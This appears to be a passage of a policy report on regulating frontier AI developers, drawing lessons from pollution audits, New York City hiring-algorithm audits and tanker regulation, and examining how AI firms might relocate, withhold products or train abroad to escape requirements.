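Illinois and California both forbid payment that depends on the audit's result. This stops the crudest form of influence, but a developer can still put pressure on an auditor if it can hire a different one next year. The Illinois Act also bars the auditor and developer from having a "financial interest" in each other, but it doesn't specify whether a separate consulting contract counts, which could matter. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that Arthur Andersen earned millions from consulting for the energy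 company Enron while auditing its accounts, and that it ignored signs of fraud.

Supporters of paid verifiers reasonably reply that an auditor needs a good reputation. If investors and customers know that an auditor approves everybody, its approval is worthless and developers have no reason to pay for it. This gives auditors a reason to be strict when readers of their reports can tell a strict auditor from a lenient one and care about the difference. But a developer that the law requires to have an audit may accept any report that satisfies the law, as the Gujarat factories evidently did.

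### Hiring algorithms in New York City

An audit law can also fail because few companies publish an audit. New York City has enforced an audit law since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test those tools for racial and sex bias every year, publish the results, and tell applicants about the tool.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. They found reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

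The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool or has decided that its tool falls outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

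The results of the published audits were also suspiciously good. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most successful group, so if a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 is a traditional warning sign of discrimination in American employment law, and nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results had good reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

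The Illinois law leaves less room for this. It covers developers above set levels of revenue and computing power, and officials can check which developers filed disclosure statements against the published audits, so a missing audit should be obvious. Developers know more than officials about how much computing power they used, but there are few enough developers for officials to ask each one.

Illinois developers have more control over the content of the audit than New York employers did, because they write the framework and make the redactions. New York employers could not choose which groups the auditor compared.

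### Making auditors more independent

Koivula and Tlaie propose a central payment system for AI that closely resembles Gujarat's. Frontier developers would pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI, which was about $10 million to $50 million for each leading company at mid-2025 investment levels. Even $50 million is less than seven hours of Anthropic's revenue, so the cost should not be an obstacle.

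Voluntary contributions are a weakness of the plan. It relies on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring developers together and provide the initial funding. A developer that disliked an assessor could threaten to leave the fund, and one that never joined would pay nothing. A law making payment compulsory could solve both problems. Anthropic's June plan also mentions pooled or government funding, so at least one large developer accepts the idea in principle.

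Assigning auditors prevents developers from shopping for a lenient one. An agency or fund could choose at random from a list of qualified firms, as the Gujarat researchers did, but this achieves little if only two or three firms qualify. Developers also reasonably worry about secrets, since a firm assigned to examine one developer's weights and training methods might work for a rival the next year. Confidentiality rules and reviews on the developer's premises would reduce this risk.

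Rotation is a milder remedy that has a developer change auditors every few years. Each auditor then has less future income to protect, and its successor may notice what it missed. But each new auditor has to learn how the developer works, which is expensive when the developer's systems change every few months.

A licence gives an auditor something to lose besides its client. Brundage and colleagues prefer the model of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after Enron's collapse to inspect the auditors of listed companies. They propose a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI. It could withdraw accreditation from a careless audit firm, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Licensing alone was not enough in Gujarat, where the regulator already certified auditors. Someone has to repeat part of the auditors' work so that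 the regulator can learn which licences to revoke.

Auditors could also owe damages for careless reports. Four technology and business groups told California legislators that auditors should face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence. The threat would be real for a large accounting firm. A small nonprofit with a few million dollars would be judgment-proof in any major disaster, and strict liability might drive it out of the business. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices. (The Institute for Law & AI would rely on insurers instead.)

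Paying auditors centrally and back-checking their work is the approach with the best evidence. None of the three state laws requires either measure. The FRONTIER Act would also leave developers to hire their own verifiers, though the government would license those verifiers.

This choice also matters for the main argument for private verifiers. Gillian Hadfield, who calls the idea "regulatory markets", and other supporters argue that legislators understand frontier AI less well than developers do, and that fixed rules go out of date. Competing verifiers could keep improving their standards. But verifiers compete to please whoever hires them. If developers do the hiring, verifiers can win business by offering quick, friendly audits, whereas a fund that compared audits with back-checks would have reason to hire the most accurate firm.

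### Too few people to do the work

In their letter to the legislators, the same four groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of conduct and the resources for complex audits. These groups were opposing a bill, but supporters of auditing describe similar problems. Koivula and Tlaie note that many assessors are small and depend either on the companies they assess or on unpredictable donations.

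Opponents of the Illinois law argued that it was premature for this reason. NYU Stern answers that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that a legal requirement will create demand for the missing skills. Californian cities' green-building rules created similar demand, but building professionals could study for an existing certificate, whereas nobody has yet agreed what a frontier AI auditor should know.

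The Illinois audits would need few people. If ten developers each needed a team of eight for three months, the work would occupy about 20 people full time. Accountants and security specialists could do part of it, and California's special treatment of accountants should bring large firms into the market. The shortage of auditors would be much worse under a law like the FRONTIER Act, which requires continuing judgments about whether safeguards are adequate, or under Amodei's June proposal for compulsory outside tests of the most powerful models. Those tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a model that failed could be blocked.

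Many of the people who could make those judgments work for frontier developers or used to. Former employees may still own shares in the company, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that they often cannot sell them for some time. California's 12-month rule would keep a researcher who had just left OpenAI's safety team from auditing that team's work, but the same researcher could audit Anthropic while still owning OpenAI shares. Stricter rules would remove such conflicts but shrink an already small pool of auditors.

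A government could ease the shortage by paying to train auditors who have never worked for a developer, or by lending its own experts to audit teams. Until then, it can ask for audits that existing auditors can do well. An auditor without frontier expertise can still establish whether a promised test took place, when it finished and whether anyone overruled the result. If a standard specifies which tests every developer must run before release, the findings will be comparable between rivals, even if nobody outside the companies can yet judge whether the tests are good enough.

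## How did shipping deal with owners who register where rules are loosest?

A shipowner can escape a country's safety rules by registering the ship under another flag, which takes some paperwork but doesn't change the business. Port authorities, insurers, inspectors and customers still held most oil tankers to common standards, using close equivalents of market access, insurance, audits and procurement. Tanker spills of seven tonnes or more fell from about 79 a year in the 1970s to about seven a year so far in the 2020s, according to *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* (2026) by ITOPF, a non-profit that helps clean up spills. Since 2022, however, many tankers carrying Russian oil have left this system for other flags, insurers and buyers.

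### Why owners can choose their regulator

Every merchant ship must be registered in one country. That country, the flag state, enforces the rules on board and is responsible for inspecting the ship and issuing its safety certificates. Open registries, often called flags of convenience, accept ships with foreign owners, who can save on taxes and crew wages. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands run the largest.

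A country can run a ship register without having a harbour, and it earns fees from every ship it registers. A company in Singapore has run Tuvalu's register, and Beefeater Fella (2026), in *The Shadow Fleet*, describes companies that run foreign registers from offices in the United States. A country that tightens its rules may lose this income to a more lenient one. Norway lost so many ships to cheaper flags that it opened a second register with more competitive terms in 1987. AI developers fear the same kind of race, but in shipping the competitors were governments.

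Many owners also put each ship in a separate company. After a spill, that company may own nothing but a wreck, so it is "judgment-proof", meaning it cannot pay the damages a court awards.

### Inspections in port

A country can inspect ships that visit its ports, wherever they are registered. In 1982 fourteen European countries agreed to coordinate their inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, which now has 27 members (Paris MoU, 2026). Inspectors check ships against international rules on safety, pollution and working conditions, and can detain a ship until its owner fixes the faults. Members share the results in a database, so inspectors in one member country can see whether a ship failed an inspection in another.

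Members of the Paris MoU carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found faults in 60% of them, according to its *Port State Control* (2026). They detained ships 688 times and banned ships from their ports 19 times.

The organisation uses these records to rank flags against a benchmark detention rate of 7% over three years. If a flag's rate differs from the benchmark by more than chance would explain, it goes on the White List if the rate is lower and the Black List if it is higher. All other flags go on the Grey List. Ships registered in Panama, for example, had 5,731 inspections, so the benchmark was 401 detentions. After allowing for chance, the White List limit was 369. Panama had 338, which put it on the White List.

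| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The three largest open registries are all on the White List, so an open registry is not necessarily a lax one. The ranking matters to owners because only ships with a White List flag can count as low-risk. Inspectors normally check low-risk ships every two to three years and high-risk ships every five or six months. A registry that admits bad ships therefore becomes less attractive to good owners.

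Knapp and Franses (2007), in *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*, studied 183,819 inspections over six years. They could measure an effect of inspections on the probability of very serious accidents, but not of less serious ones. Inspectors target dangerous ships, which can make inspections seem less effective than they are.

The detention rate rose from 2.99% in 2019 to 4.18% in 2025. The Paris organisation found no single cause but sees the rise as a possible sign of falling standards.

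### America's conditions of entry

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which set two conditions for tankers trading with the United States, whatever their flag.

The owner must first prove that it can pay for a spill. *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills* (Homan and Steiner, 2008) gives the amount as $10 million or $1,200 per gross ton (a measure of a ship's volume), whichever is greater. A tanker of 50,000 gross tons would need $60 million of cover. An owner guilty of gross negligence has unlimited liability. Under the U.S. Code, officials can turn away, detain or seize a ship whose owner lacks this proof.

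The requirement nearly failed because the usual insurers refused to act as guarantors. Most shipowners buy liability insurance from mutuals called protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, and these clubs turned down the Coast Guard's request to provide guarantees (Marine Link's *OPA 90 Update*). One club, West of England, explained in *OPA 90* (1994) that a guarantor would have to accept direct claims from pollution victims. Six members of Congress asked for a delay, warning of "a serious disruption of our nation's imported oil supply", according to The Royal Gazette. Six days before the deadline of 28 December 1994, only two companies, both in Bermuda, were ready to provide guarantees (The Royal Gazette's *Full steam ahead for Bermuda pair Shoreline and First Line*).

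Shoreline, one of the two companies, said in an interview with Brewer (2003), in *Shipowners equipped to navigate oil spill risk*, that the expected "train wreck" never came. By then Shoreline had 1,370 members. The managers of three clubs had also helped to set up another guarantor in 1996, according to UK P&I Club's *Circular 4/98* (1998).

The other Bermuda company, First Line, planned to charge tankers carrying heavier oils 50 cents per gross ton a year, plus 25 to 40 cents per gross ton for each voyage, depending on the ship's age (Maritime Reporter (1994)). At those rates, a tanker of 50,000 gross tons making six voyages a year would cost its owner between $100,000 and $145,000, which gave owners some reason to use newer ships. First Line would also pay when a club would not, such as when an owner had not paid its contributions. When a ship ran aground off Honolulu and its owners could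 not be found, the Coast Guard ordered First Line to pay $300,000 to remove it (The Royal Gazette, *First Line facing new COFR threat*).

This is encouraging for compulsory AI insurance, because new guarantors appeared once the government set a firm deadline. But their task was much easier than insuring a frontier developer would be. They guaranteed tens of millions of dollars per ship, not billions, against a kind of accident insurers had known for decades. In most cases a club's ordinary insurance would pay first.

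The second condition was a double hull, which puts a second layer of steel between the oil and the sea. The Act scheduled the phase-out of single-hull tankers from 1995 to 2015. A double-hull tanker cost 9% to 17% more to build and 5% to 13% more to run, according to *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), a review by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body. For the world fleet, that came to about $30 billion over 20 years, or 10 cents per barrel of oil. Owners could expect to recover much of this through higher freight rates, since their competitors had the same costs.

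An American rule alone could have sent the old tankers to other countries, so in November 1990 the United States proposed similar requirements to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. The IMO then adopted its own phase-out. Much of the worldwide change therefore came by treaty rather than through Bradford's Brussels effect.

The rule had gaps. Large single-hull tankers could keep serving the American market until 2015 if they unloaded offshore. Some owners met the rule with a poor design, in which each cargo tank ran the full width of the ship. The National Research Council calculated that these ships would spill about twice as much oil on average as double-hull tankers with divided tanks. More than half of the smaller double-hull tankers had this layout, because regulators had required a second hull without first updating the design rules.

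### Classification societies and the *Erika*

Classification societies are shipping's paid auditors. They write technical rules for hulls and machinery, survey ships and certify those that pass. Many flag states also let them issue official safety certificates.

Insurers give these certificates much of their force. The P&I clubs in the International Group insure about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, and they can refuse to pay if a ship loses its classification. An owner therefore needs a classification society's approval to keep its insurance, and needs insurance to enter many ports. But the owner chooses and pays the society, just as most factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors.

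In December 1999 the *Erika*, a 24-year-old Maltese-flagged tanker, broke in two in a storm off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The ship was badly corroded. Its owner had moved it to the Italian classification society RINA in 1998, and RINA had certified it. Port inspectors had let it sail, a P&I club had insured it, and the oil company Total had approved it before chartering it. French courts later convicted RINA and Total of negligence, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

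The *Erika* had passed every check, which suggests that the checks were less independent than they looked. Its insurer relied on the classification society, and port inspectors usually begin with a ship's certificates and look further only if something seems wrong. If all four checks rest on the same survey, they give little more protection than one. Checks on AI could have the same weakness if insurers, government buyers and regulators all relied on one auditor's report.

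The European Union responded by tightening port inspections and its supervision of classification societies, which can now lose their EU recognition for poor work. It also set up a maritime safety agency that inspects the societies.

Port inspections also check the societies' work. The Paris organisation records which serious faults a society should have caught and publishes a ranking of the societies. This resembles the back-checks in Gujarat. In 2025 the organisation reported that the quality of some societies had measurably declined, although few were in the lowest category.

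### Oil companies as customers

An oil company that charters a tanker risks damage to its reputation and possibly a lawsuit if the ship sinks. Large oil companies therefore have tankers inspected before hiring them, a practice called vetting. Since 1993 they have shared inspection reports through an industry database, so an owner with a bad report can lose business from many customers at once.

Vetting by the major oil companies is a private procurement condition, and it covers a far larger share of the tanker market than government contracts do of the AI market. A tanker owner they reject loses many of its best customers. But customers can also miss serious faults, as they did with the *Erika*.

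The National Research Council found that some major oil companies had left the tanker business, largely to avoid tougher liability, and that independent owners had taken a larger share. Some of the risk therefore passed from very rich companies to owners with less to lose. Vetting and compulsory guarantees made this shift less dangerous.

### What happened to spills

| Period | Large spills a year (over 700 tonnes) | Medium spills a year (7 to 700 tonnes) | Total oil spilled (tonnes) |
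|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 24.5 | 54.3 | 3,195,000 |
| 1980s | 9.4 | 36.0 | 1,175,000 |
| 1990s | 7.7 | 28.1 | 1,134,000 |
| 2000s | 3.2 | 14.9 | 196,000 |
| 2010s | 1.8 | 4.5 | 164,000 |
| 2020–2025 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 42,000 |

These ITOPF figures cover accidents and exclude acts of war. The number of large ships lost each year has also fallen, from more than 200 in the early 1990s to a few dozen now.

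The number of large spills fell by 62% from the 1970s to the 1980s, when port inspections were still new and the American law did not yet exist, so the law cannot explain that fall. It may explain part of the 58% fall from the 1990s to the 2000s, but by then several other measures were also in force.

After the law passed, the first improvement was that American waters had no tanker spill of more than a million gallons between 1991 and 1995. Double hulls had little to do with this, since the first compulsory retirements of single-hull ships came only in 1995. The National Research Council credited owners' fear of the cost of a spill, along with port inspections, stricter classification societies and checks by charterers. This was a committee's judgement, and the committee did not have enough data to show that ships had become better.

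Homan and Steiner tested the law statistically, using American spills from 1976 to 2004. They allowed for the amount of oil shipped, the number and size of tankers, the price of oil and the cost of repairs, and found that both higher liability and double hulls reduced the number of spills. Their measure of liability only marks the years from 1991 onwards, so it also includes the effect of any other improvements at that time. The evidence that double hulls make spills smaller is more direct. In accidents the Coast Guard investigated between 2001 and 2008, double hulls reduced the size of spills by 62% on average for tanker ships and 20% for barges.

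Shoreline told Brewer that a review ordered by Congress had found liability and the guarantees to be the most effective part of the law. Shoreline sells those guarantees, but the timing of the early improvement is consistent with that finding, because liability could change owners' behaviour as soon as they feared a large bill, whereas replacing the fleet took decades.

### The tankers that left the system

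In December 2022 the G7 countries and the European Union barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian crude oil sold above a price cap. Most P&I clubs in the International Group had to comply. Governments were now using insurance to reduce Russia's income. An owner who wanted to carry Russian oil sold above the cap had to do without the clubs' insurance, however safe the ship was.

A "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers with hidden owners took over much of this trade. By one estimate, it has about 1,000 ships, or 15% to 20% of the world's tankers (FleetLeaks, *Shadow Tankers Rise*, 2026). Estimates vary with the definition. Beefeater Fella notes that the KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research centre, counts only ships that have neither International Group insurance nor links to G7 countries and their partners. In September 2026, shadow tankers under sanctions carried 67% of Russia's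 seaborne crude, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026).

Many of these tankers used flags from small registers, and some claimed flags they had no right to fly. A ship with a false flag has no nationality, so a foreign navy may board it at sea. European countries began to detain such ships, and the number of shadow tankers with false flags fell from 120 to 48. But many owners switched to the Russian flag, which is harder to enforce against. The number of tankers delivering oil under that flag rose from 22 to 50 over a year, and Russian warships have begun to escort tankers through the English Channel. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air counted 107 tankers that had moved to the Russian register since January 2025, most of them already under sanctions (The Insider, *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched to the Russian*,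 2026).

Insurance is the most worrying gap. Some shadow tankers have cover from Russian insurers, whose ability to pay for a large spill is hard to check, and others may have none. In 2026 the *Caroline Bezengi*, a 25-year-old tanker carrying 800,000 barrels of Russian crude, ran aground in a marine reserve off Oman. FleetLeaks estimated that the clean-up would cost $200 million to $500 million. The company that owned the ship had already dissolved, the ship's flag state had suspended the register for fraud, and no insurer had come forward.

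Port inspections miss many of these ships as well. The Paris organisation warns that substandard ships may pass along its members' coasts without calling at a port, so its inspectors never board them. The threat of exclusion worked while tankers shut out of Western ports and insurance had few other ways to make money. Russia now offers them cargoes, a flag and insurance, and buyers in China and India take much of the oil.

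In October 2026 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that Washington would move some ships back into the lawful fleet (Morizur, in *Can a US-Approved Sale Clean a Shadow Fleet Tanker?*). This would bring those ships back under normal inspection, but owners could also learn that they can leave the system, profit and return.

### Which of these conditions does AI have?

The measures worked on tankers partly because few places were worth delivering oil to, so an owner shut out of American and European ports lost too much trade. Most leading AI developers would likewise find it very expensive to give up the United States or Europe. A developer with a large protected market at home has less to lose, like the owner of a tanker carrying Russian oil to China.

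Ships are also easy to see. A loaded tanker is hundreds of metres long, has to come into port, and stays the same from one port to the next. People can see a data centre but not what its chips are computing. A developer can change a model overnight, use it internally without releasing it, or publish its weights for anyone to copy. A model that people download for free doesn't pass through a checkpoint like a port.

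Port inspectors enforce technical rules that most flag states have accepted by treaty, so owners and inspectors largely agree on what counts as a fault. Frontier AI has no comparable rules. Even detailed rules can miss the main danger, as the *Erika* and the badly designed double hulls showed.

AI also lacks shared inspection records. The GSA clause does not require the American government to publish its test results, and developers in Illinois will redact their own audit reports. This may be the easiest gap to close. The Paris system began as a voluntary agreement between fourteen countries, and the three American states with frontier AI laws could likewise agree to pool incident reports and audit findings. Officials in one state could then check whether a developer had told another state something different.

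## Do AI companies move, withdraw or lose customers to escape requirements?

AI developers have threatened to leave places with strict rules more often than they have left. Some have kept products out of Europe, usually for less than a year, and Chinese developers have rented computers abroad to get around American chip controls. Even if no developer moves, customers can switch to a model that anyone can download, and this weakens a common requirement more than any other way of escaping it.

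| Escape | Rules it can avoid | Cost to a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the legal seat | Rules tied to where a company is based | Low on paper, high if the staff must move too |
| Moving training to other data centres | Rules tied to where the computers are | Months of delay if the new site lacks power |
| Withholding a product from one market | Rules on sales in that market | The product's sales there |
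| Keeping a model for internal use | Rules triggered by a sale or release | All the model's sales |
| Customers switching suppliers | Any rule that misses the new supplier | The customers who leave |

### Threats to leave California

In August 2024 California's legislature was about to vote on SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans and hire outside auditors. OpenAI warned that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". Unnamed sources said the company had paused plans to expand its San Francisco offices, according to The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California’s AI bill threatens US innovation*. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, called the claim that companies would leave "nonsensical", because the bill would apply to any company doing business in California. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill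 that September, so OpenAI's warning was never tested.

California passed a lighter law, SB 53, a year later, and no leading developer appears to have left because of it. OpenAI's leaders discussed leaving in September 2025, but because officials were resisting its plan to become a for-profit company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. The company said it had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). It later agreed to give the state's attorney general 21 days' notice before moving its headquarters.

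OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he took this back within days. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) told California's governor that it was the first American AI company to announce that it would sign the EU's code of practice, and asked the state to align its rules with such standards. A year later it asked California for more regulation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

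The closest case to an AI company leaving is that of xAI, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX had announced in 2024 that it would move from California to Texas. But its owner, Elon Musk, blamed a state law about schools, and a few weeks later he publicly supported SB 1047, California's AI safety bill.

Registering a company elsewhere costs little more than lawyers' fees and perhaps some tax. Moving its researchers is much harder, since many could join a rival in San Francisco instead. Neither step exempts the company from rules that apply to anyone selling in a market, as the EU's duties do.

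A company has more reason to move its headquarters when a rule depends on where it is based. Under American chip licensing rules, a buyer needs a licence if its ultimate parent is based in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In 2025 the start-up behind Manus, an AI agent built on other companies' models, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore, and many observers saw the move as a way around American restrictions.

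### Training in someone else's data centre

Training is easier to move than staff, because engineers can run computers on another continent. American export controls stop Chinese developers from buying Nvidia's best chips, but these developers could rent the same chips in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that an American agency was mapping these rentals in August 2026, after the Beijing company Moonshot released a strong model, Kimi K3. A think tank estimated that overseas rentals could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027 (ABC News, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, 2026).

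On 19 November 2026 the US government moved to close this route. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social networks.

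The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, whereas developers train frontier models on tens of thousands. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains two terms that make the rule harder to avoid. Officials add up the computing power of linked data centres, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting one customer's computing across several connected buildings. The rule also covers an operator that takes on Chinese customers after receiving the chips.

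Before the announcement, Chinese firms were rushing to reserve computing capacity abroad, according to unnamed Reuters sources cited in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Within days of the announcement, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for a data centre in Indonesia (The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*). Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models, according to ABC News.

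The rule is meant to hold Chinese companies back rather than make them careful, but it matters for safety requirements because it shows how a government could regulate training that moves abroad. American companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres (Bresnick, 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). A licence for those chips could in principle include a safety condition, so chip supply is another layer that AI developers share. It is not yet known whether officials can enforce the November rule, which is only a few weeks old and gives existing suppliers until February to comply.

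An American frontier developer has less to gain from training abroad, because most AI rules it faces depend on where it sells or uses a model. It could also lose time, and Phillips-Robins finds in *The Compute Coalition* that how quickly a site can get electricity affects a data centre's return more than energy prices or tax breaks do. A safety rule that applied only to training in one country would therefore probably drive few data centres away unless it delayed them by several months.

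### Products withheld from Europe

Developers have carried out their threats most often by launching late in Europe.

| Product | What happened | Law or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | Opened in the US and Britain in March 2023, in the EU in July | Data protection |
| Meta's AI assistant | EU launch put off in June 2024; a text-only version arrived in March 2025 | Data protection |
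| Apple Intelligence | On American iPhones in October 2024, on EU iPhones in spring 2025 | Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Licences of September 2024 and April 2025 excluded companies and individuals based in the EU | "Unpredictable" regulation |

The first three products reached Europe four to nine months late. Meta's licence restriction lasted longer, but it still let Europeans use products that others had built on the models. A European company could buy such a product from an American competitor but could not build one itself, so the licence put more pressure on European businesses than on consumers.

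These disputes were mostly about personal data and competition, and none of the companies was avoiding a test for dangerous abilities. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. The cases show that developers will accept a few months without European sales of a new product, but they are poor evidence of how developers would respond to a safety duty.

Leaving Europe for good would cost far more. Assuming Europe accounts for a fifth of Anthropic's sales, the company would give up about $13 billion in sales a year. The largest fine it could face for breaching the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models is about $2 billion, so even paying that fine every year would cost less than leaving.

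If a model was carelessly developed, delaying its launch in Europe protects Europeans for a while. The delay doesn't protect people elsewhere, and some harms, such as cyberattacks, can reach Europe from markets where the model is on sale.

### Models that are never sold

A developer can avoid every duty that a sale triggers by keeping the model to itself. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release a model that strong for many months. OpenAI gave no sign that it was avoiding a rule, but the case shows that a developer can have a much more capable system than the public has for months.

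Withholding a model from sale is normally the most expensive way to escape requirements, since the developer earns nothing from it while rivals sell theirs. It becomes cheaper if the model is valuable mainly for research. Anthropic's core plan is to have its models help build their successors, and a developer with that plan could sell an older model and use its best one only internally.

Government contract conditions and sales rules would then not cover the most dangerous system. The state laws do better because the safety frameworks they require must also cover internal use.

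### Downloadable models

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them, and anyone with enough chips can then run the model without its original safeguards. How much such models matter here depends on how much worse they are than the leading closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners.

| Comparison | How far downloadable models lag |
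|---|---|
| General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |

The first figure comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, and the others come from its *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI safety institute found a similar lag for hacking, four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The general figure may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for as easily.

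Downloadable models lag closed ones by four months, which limits how long regulators can delay closed models alone. If every closed developer waited six weeks, the lead would shrink to about two and a half months, and a four-month wait would eliminate it. This somewhat overstates the problem, because developers of downloadable models learn from closed ones and might slow down too if closed developers did.

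Buyers can switch models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the median downloadable frontier model was about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90% cheaper. A programmer can sometimes change models by editing one line of code.

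So far, customers have not switched developers in numbers that hurt the leading companies. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% that quarter. If most customers will not leave for a 15% discount, few will leave because testing and documentation add 1% to the price. A filter that keeps blocking legitimate work is more likely to drive customers away, especially the security specialists and biologists whom such filters affect most.

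Malicious users, by contrast, can use a less capable model if it is good enough and has no safeguards. A filter that blocks hacking requests to a closed model therefore delays criminals' access to a given level of ability by perhaps six or seven months, until a downloadable model catches up. The delay helps if software companies use it to fix security flaws in their products.

Governments can regulate downloadable models through the companies that host them. Most companies rent access to large models from a host instead of running them on their own chips. Bresnick counts at least 16 hosts outside China that offer DeepSeek's latest model, including Amazon. Governments can enforce rules against these hosts because they have offices, customers and bank accounts. A market-access rule could require a host to test a model and filter its use before offering it, regardless of who trained it. Ordinary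 businesses would then have less reason to switch to downloadable models to avoid safeguards. The rule would not stop a criminal group or a foreign government that runs the model itself.

### What happened under environmental rules

Pollution rules generally have small effects on competitiveness, according to a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). Manufacturers have long warned that such rules would drive factories abroad, and economists have had decades to test that claim.

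The largest effects appeared inside the United States. Under the Clean Air Act, counties whose air failed federal standards had to impose stricter rules on polluting factories. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone, 2002) found that these counties lost about 590,000 jobs and $75 billion of output in polluting industries between 1972 and 1987, relative to other counties. The country as a whole lost fewer jobs than that, because any job that moved from a strict county to a lenient one widened the gap between them by two.

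*US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) found that the same law led the American companies it affected to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. The companies did not especially favour developing countries, where rules were probably weakest.

Europe's carbon market, which makes factories hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, is a test of whether companies move to escape rules that apply across many countries. *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) followed the emissions of 1,122 companies from 2007 to 2014 and found no evidence that they had shifted emissions out of Europe. Permits were cheap for much of that time and many factories got them free, so the result is weak evidence of how companies would respond to an expensive rule.

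What has happened with AI fits the pattern that companies move more readily to the next county than to another continent, and seldom move at all because of small costs. Factories also stay because their machinery is fixed and cement is expensive to transport, whereas an AI model can serve a customer in Brazil from Virginia or Singapore at almost the same cost. Leakage is therefore a greater danger for AI than it was for cement. Relocation matters less, because a developer that moves still has to meet the rules wherever it sells.

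To counter leakage, the EU has since January 2026 charged importers of goods such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser for the carbon emitted in making them, less any carbon price already paid abroad. At a carbon price of €80 per tonne, a tonne of foreign steel that caused two tonnes of emissions would eventually cost an extra €160. The 2023 law phases in the charge until 2034, as European factories lose their free permits.

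A safety requirement on every model sold in a market works like a carbon border charge, since it puts the same cost on domestic and foreign suppliers there. Neither measure evens out costs in other countries. A European steelmaker selling in Brazil has still paid for its carbon emissions, while its Chinese competitor may not have. Similarly, an American AI developer selling there has still paid for safety tests that DeepSeek could skip.

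### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

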